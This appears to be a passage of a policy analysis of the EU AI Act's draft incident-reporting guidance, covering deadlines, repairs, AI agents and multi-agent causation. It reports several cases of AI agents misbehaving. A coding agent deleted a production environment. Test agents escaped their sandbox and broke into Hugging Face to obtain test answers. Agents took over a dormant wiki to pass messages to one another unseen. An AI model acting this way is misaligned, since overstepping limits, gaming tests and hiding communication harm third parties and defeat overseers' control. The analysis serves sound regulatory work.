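AFME objected that deployers get only 24 hours when providers have 15 days, and saw no clear reason for the difference. One reason is that a deployer, such as the ambulance service, only has to pass on what it has noticed, whereas the provider must identify the fault, assess the risk and correct it. The provider often can't begin until the deployer tells it about the incident. If the ambulance service also had 15 days, the provider might not hear of the death until 16 March, and its own ten days would then run until 26 March.

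AFME's comparison still exposes an inconsistency. The Act requires both providers and deployers to act "immediately", but the Commission defines the word as 24 hours only for deployers. If an ambulance service using an AI system has 24 hours, it is hard to see why the software company providing it should have longer once it has established a likely link. The Commission could fix this by giving both 24 hours to send a brief alert and leaving the provider the rest of its time for a fuller report, much as NIS2 does.

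AFME also suggested that a deployer should not have to report an incident if the provider reports it. This would save paperwork when the provider has already reported, but the deployer will usually be the first to know, so there will often be no provider's report to rely on at the 24-hour mark. Where many deployers use the same software, their separate notices also help an authority see how far a fault has spread. A one-line notice that refers to the provider's report would preserve that information with little paperwork.

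AFME's request for guidance on when a deployer must take over the provider's duties is easier to support. BSA (2025) likewise asked for "workable expectations for providers and deployers". The draft's only criterion is 24 hours without an answer from the provider, which a small software firm would meet just by closing for the weekend. Requiring providers to staff an emergency contact at all times would prevent most of these cases.

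### Repairs and evidence

Article 73(6) requires providers to inform the authorities before altering the system. The European Commission's examples of relevant alterations, in paragraph 43, include updating the software of components involved in the incident, overwriting training data, disabling monitoring tools and modifying log files.

AFME disagreed, because responding to an incident generally involves software updates, hardware replacements or configuration changes. It wanted the restriction to cover only action that "may significantly affect" an investigation, so that companies could respond unhindered. AFME has some grounds for concern, because the Act restricts *investigations* that alter the system, while paragraph 42 of the Commission's draft extends the rule to "any change" that could impair the assessment, which would include an ordinary repair.

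Still, the rule is less of an obstacle than AFME implies. The provider has to inform the authorities but does not have to wait for their permission. In the emergency-call case, it could send a short message on 2 March and install a correction an hour later. Meanwhile, the ambulance service could stop using the rankings and let dispatchers decide, which need not involve changing the software.

Adding "significantly" would also leave the provider to judge whether a change is significant at the time when it knows least about what went wrong. Suppose an engineer changes the weight that the software gives to the words "chest pain" and thinks the change trivial. If that weight caused the downgrade and nobody kept the old version, investigators can't replay the call to see why the software ranked it as routine. The provider also has a reason to call a change insignificant, since the investigation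 may show that it was at fault.

A company can copy software before repairing it, so the Commission could let providers make urgent repairs at once if they first saved the model version, settings, logs and inputs, and told the authority the same day. The Commission would need to draft this exception carefully to fit Article 73(6), which requires providers to notify the authority before making any change that may affect the evidence. But it would meet most of AFME's concern, and AFME asked for a secure way to send authorities such material.

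Copying works less well when another company owns part of the system. In AFME's example, a recruitment system becomes biased after a model update. The system's provider can save its own logs and settings, but it may have no copy of the earlier model, and the model's supplier could issue another update the next day without knowing about the incident. The Commission could use the last item in paragraph 43, which it left blank, to say what a provider must do about changes by its suppliers.

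## Does the draft work for AI agents?

An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps and uses tools, such as a browser or a booking system, with little human direction. The European Commission never mentions agents in the draft. In its examples of indirect harm, a system scores or classifies something and a person then acts on the result, but an agent can take that action without a person.

### What is the agent supposed to do?

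Paragraph 10 of the Commission's draft defines a malfunction as a failure to perform as intended, or to reach the performance the provider has stated for the system's intended purpose and foreseeable misuse. Allocating housing assistance is a high-risk use under Annex III. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) uses it as an example of a task with no single correct output, because the agent must balance speed, equity and fraud prevention. If two families qualify and only one flat is free, there is no correct answer against which to check the agent's choice.

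However, the provider does not have to find a malfunction, because the Act also covers incidents, and the Commission's examples of these include "unexpected system behaviour". If the agent starts closing applications whenever a family takes more than a day to reply, and nobody told it to, that is an incident even if its overall results look good. The category is very broad for agents, since people use them to avoid planning every step. But this breadth causes few problems, because unexpected behaviour is reportable only if it leads to one of the Act's four harms.

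Intended purpose is harder to apply when an agent has no particular purpose. Suppose a firm sells an agent for "office work", and a shop owner tells it to go through 200 job applications. Annex III lists hiring as a high-risk use, but not office work. Under Article 25 of the Act, a business that uses a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose can become its provider. The shop owner might then have to investigate and report serious incidents involving an agent that somebody else built. The software firm would say that it never intended the agent for hiring, although that use was foreseeable. The Commission could help a great deal by working through one such case in the final guidance.

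Many harmful agents would fall outside Article 73. Gardhouse and Oueslati describe how Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live production environment in December 2025 and caused a 13-hour regional outage of Amazon's cloud service. Article 73 would not cover this incident because coding is not a listed high-risk use and the outage was reversible. In February 2026, another agent published an article attacking a volunteer who had rejected its software contribution. Even if that agent had been high-risk, an attack on one person would probably not meet the Commission's large-scale test for fundamental rights.

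### One system, one event, one cause

Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz argue in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (2026) that the draft has a loophole, which they say they raised in the consultation. In their view, the Commission assumes that harm is caused by a single failure of one system. Harm can also emerge from how several systems react to each other, even if none is faulty.

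They are largely right that the draft focuses on single AI systems. Article 3(49) refers to "an AI system", and none of the Commission's four examples of indirect causation has a second AI system as the intermediate step. In a footnote, the Commission quotes the OECD's broader definition, which covers a "series of events" and "one or more AI systems".

The other two complaints are weaker. The draft covers more than single events, since the Commission's examples of reportable discrimination are all patterns built up over many decisions. The but-for test also allows for more than one cause. If a harm would have been avoided by preventing either one of two errors, both errors are causes.

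The examples in the article do little to support its argument, because Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems and most of the examples don't involve one.

| Example | High-risk system? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel-pricing algorithms in Germany reacted to each other and prices rose | No | Annex III does not list retail pricing |
| Automated trading systems wiped nearly $1 trillion off share prices within minutes in the 2010 "Flash Crash" | No | Annex III does not list trading |
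| Attackers used Anthropic's Claude for a large cyberattack, which Anthropic reported in November 2025 | No | Claude is a general-purpose model, so Article 55 is the relevant rule |
| The Russian network Pravda got pro-Kremlin narratives into several AI models | No | These are also general-purpose models |
| Somebody feeds false data to AI systems that control a power grid (hypothetical) | Yes, if they are safety components | Annex III lists electricity supply |

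The power grid is the best example, but even there the Commission would require reports only on violations of fundamental rights, because it considers the reporting rules in other infrastructure laws equivalent. Rewording the guidance could not bring in fuel pricing or share trading; lawmakers would have to change the Act.

Fernández Ashman and colleagues also write, incorrectly, that the guidelines "will be legally binding from August 2026"; guidance only gives the Commission's interpretation of the Act. Article 73 also does not protect "collective interests", such as public health and democratic institutions, as a separate category of harm. The draft uses them only to decide whether a serious incident is also a widespread infringement. One of the two forms of widespread infringement must be committed by "the same operator", which could exclude harm caused jointly by several companies' agents.

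Their more modest request is sensible. They want the Commission to state that unexpected behaviour can arise when a system interacts with other AI systems. Suppose a CV filter gives low priority to applicants with career gaps, and another firm's scheduling agent offers low-priority applicants only evening interviews. Many mothers then drop out. Each system does what its provider promised, but together they keep women out of jobs. Adding an example to paragraph 12 would make clear that this counts.

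### Two agents and one late patient

The but-for test can fail when two systems each make a mistake. Suppose a hospital uses two triage agents that come from different providers and are not medical devices. One ranks patients on arrival and the other assigns them to doctors. A patient with a crushed hand needs treatment within 60 minutes to keep it. Each agent wrongly adds a delay, and there is no other waiting time.

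| Delay from agent A | Delay from agent B | Total wait | Wait without A's error | Wait without B's error | Causes under the but-for test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 minutes | 40 minutes | 80 minutes | 40 minutes | 40 minutes | Both |
| 30 minutes | 70 minutes | 100 minutes | 70 minutes | 30 minutes | Only B |
| 70 minutes | 80 minutes | 150 minutes | 80 minutes | 70 minutes | Neither |

With delays of 40 minutes each, the patient would have kept the hand if either agent had worked properly, so both errors are causes. With delays of 70 and 80 minutes, correcting either error alone would still have left the patient waiting too long. Each provider can then argue that the other's error would have led to the same injury, so on a literal reading neither has to report, even though both errors were larger.

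The Commission's phrase "the harm in its concrete form" solves this only in some cases. If the patient would have lost two fingers after 70 or 80 minutes but lost the whole hand after 150, each agent made the injury worse, so both caused the harm that occurred. But if the hand cannot be saved after 60 minutes, the injury is the same after 70, 80 or 150. A provider could describe the harm in more detail, as the loss of a hand at 4.30 rather than 3.20, but then anything that delayed treatment, even a slow lift, would count as a cause, and the test would no longer exclude much.

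Tort law has an old rule for this problem. In a common example, two fires meet and burn down a house, and both count as causes if either would have been enough to destroy it. The Commission could adopt the same rule in one sentence.

The case with 40-minute delays may be harder to detect. A provider that sees its own agent delay a patient by 70 minutes will probably report it, especially if it knows nothing about the other agent, but one that sees a 40-minute delay will think it harmless. Only the hospital can add the two delays together. The Commission should therefore tell deployers to notify every provider whose system was involved and send each one the full timeline. The providers' reports should name the other systems so that an authority can match the reports.

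### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents escaped from an isolated environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and OpenAI identified its agents as the source on 21 July, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). The agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and one that OpenAI had not released. They reached 41 production servers and copied four private code repositories, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, which draws on OpenAI's technical report.

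*The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters's analysis for the think tank cep, attributes the incident to a group of agents that shared their discoveries. This was a multi-agent incident, but all the agents belonged to one company, so there was no doubt about who would have to report it.

Article 73 did not apply, because agents in an internal hacking test are not a high-risk system. The relevant rule is Article 55, which requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Act defines a serious incident for AI systems but not for models, so in paragraph 50 of the draft the Commission refers these providers to separate guidelines and to Commitment 9 of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that companies can follow to show compliance.

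OpenAI has signed the code, which sets a reporting limit of five days for cybersecurity breaches and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. A break-in fits the code's five-day category much better than it fits the four harms in Article 3(49). The Commission made clear when it published its template for these reports in November 2025 that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal noted.

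OpenAI told the Commission about the break-in. On 31 July, Foo (2026) quoted an EU official as saying that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed the Commission "bilaterally before they become public". Anthropic had just disclosed that its own models had hacked three organisations during cybersecurity tests. These briefings were not necessarily formal reports under Article 55. The formal report that the Commission confirmed in September concerned a different incident, at a German wiki.

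Whether OpenAI acted "without undue delay" depends on which event it had to report. Its staff noticed in late May that models were reaching the open internet. After another alert on 27 June, they decided the evaluation did not need to stop. If the escape itself was a serious incident, OpenAI had known about it for weeks before the break-in. If only the break-in counted, it may have told the Commission within days.

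### Did OpenAI have to report it?

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Küsters thinks the incident probably fell outside the reporting rules, because Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the reporting duty in Article 55 covers only models already on the market.

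Whether the incident had to be reported may depend on the involvement of GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI was already selling that model in the EU, the exemption for testing before release would not cover it, and its part in the attack could have triggered the duty to report. The next escape might involve only unreleased models. Even in July, OpenAI said the unreleased model was the main driver.

A broader argument for a duty to report rests on Article 55, which requires providers to report "relevant information about serious incidents" and does not expressly limit this to incidents caused by a model on the market. A company that sells one model with systemic risk might therefore also have to report serious incidents caused by its unreleased models. A court might reject this argument because the rest of the article is about the risks of models that the Act already covers. Still, it would be odd if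 OpenAI had to report a break-in by a released model but not the same break-in by a stronger, unreleased one.

The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so one could also argue that it stopped applying once the agents reached Hugging Face. But the Act uses "testing in real-world conditions" to mean deliberate trials outside a laboratory, and OpenAI never meant its agents to leave the test environment.

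The Commission told MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty". He has a point, because a company has to decide within days whether to report an incident, long before the Commission has finished its assessment.

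American state laws leave a similar gap. According to Arnold and Llerena, the laws of California, New York and Illinois share four categories of reportable incident. Three require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls, but only if this happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena doubt that the Hugging Face incident clearly met all these conditions, and they object that officials often need a report to find out whether an incident meets them.

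### Questions from the Commission

Article 55 has applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026, after the break-in. It can now fine providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

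The AI Office sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after finding the documents they had provided voluntarily insufficient, according to Constantin (2026) in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, citing a Euronews report. In November, the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

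Four months after the break-in, the Commission was still asking the companies how many incidents had occurred. It should already have had that number from a reporting scheme.

### Reports from outsiders

Fernández Ashman and colleagues also object that the draft gives users, researchers, civil-society groups and whistleblowers no structured way to report an incident. Article 85 of the Act lets anyone complain to a market surveillance authority about a breach, and Article 87 extends EU whistleblower protection to people who report breaches. But an outsider who notices harm will often not know whether anyone has broken the law.

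The German wiki incident shows why outside reports matter. OpenAI's agents took over the dormant site for two months in spring 2026, wrote roughly 18,000 posts and used it to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered this activity, which all existing monitoring had missed. A reporting duty that begins when the provider becomes aware of an incident cannot help if the provider doesn't notice the incident.

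OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident on 5 September, and two days later the Commission confirmed receiving a report. Neither disclosed when OpenAI filed it or under which provision. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, points out that nobody died, infrastructure kept running and the property damage was slight at most. The Act may therefore not have required OpenAI to report the incident.

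For high-risk systems, the Commission could give outsiders a short form for reporting the system, the date and the harm. A tenants' association that had collected fifty wrongly closed housing applications could send them to the authority, which could question the provider. Some complaints would be mistaken, and BSA's warning about too many trivial reports applies here too. But an authority can dismiss a weak complaint more easily than it can discover an unreported incident.

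### Proposals for agents

Gardhouse and Oueslati want technical standards for high-risk systems to address agents explicitly, and they want the AI Office to issue guidance for providers of the most capable models. Among other things, they ask how those providers should handle risks that arise only when agents interact and no single output is harmful. The code of practice acknowledges such risks but gives no guidance on reducing them. Gardhouse and Oueslati focus more on prevention than on reporting, but they also say that real control over agents requires automated logging and tools that detect anomalies. Investigators would need such logs to reconstruct how two 40-minute delays led to a patient losing a hand.

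Küsters wants the Commission to explain how companies should report serious incidents that occur before a model's release, through the code of practice, guidance on Article 55 or a separate mechanism. He compares this with aviation, where independent accident investigators cover test flights as well as certified operations. Guidance would be the quickest option, but if the exemption in Article 2(8) covers escaped agents, only lawmakers can remove it. Lagodinsky has said the Act would need updating in that case.

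Arnold and Llerena would change what triggers a report. Their proposal is for American lawmakers, but it would suit the EU as well. Companies would report incidents that are unexpected, reveal advanced capabilities in dangerous fields or expose failures of safety and security, even if nobody has been harmed. If a full report would make it harder to contain an incident, a company could send a simple notice first. Under such a rule, OpenAI would probably have had to report in late May, when it saw its models reaching the open internet.
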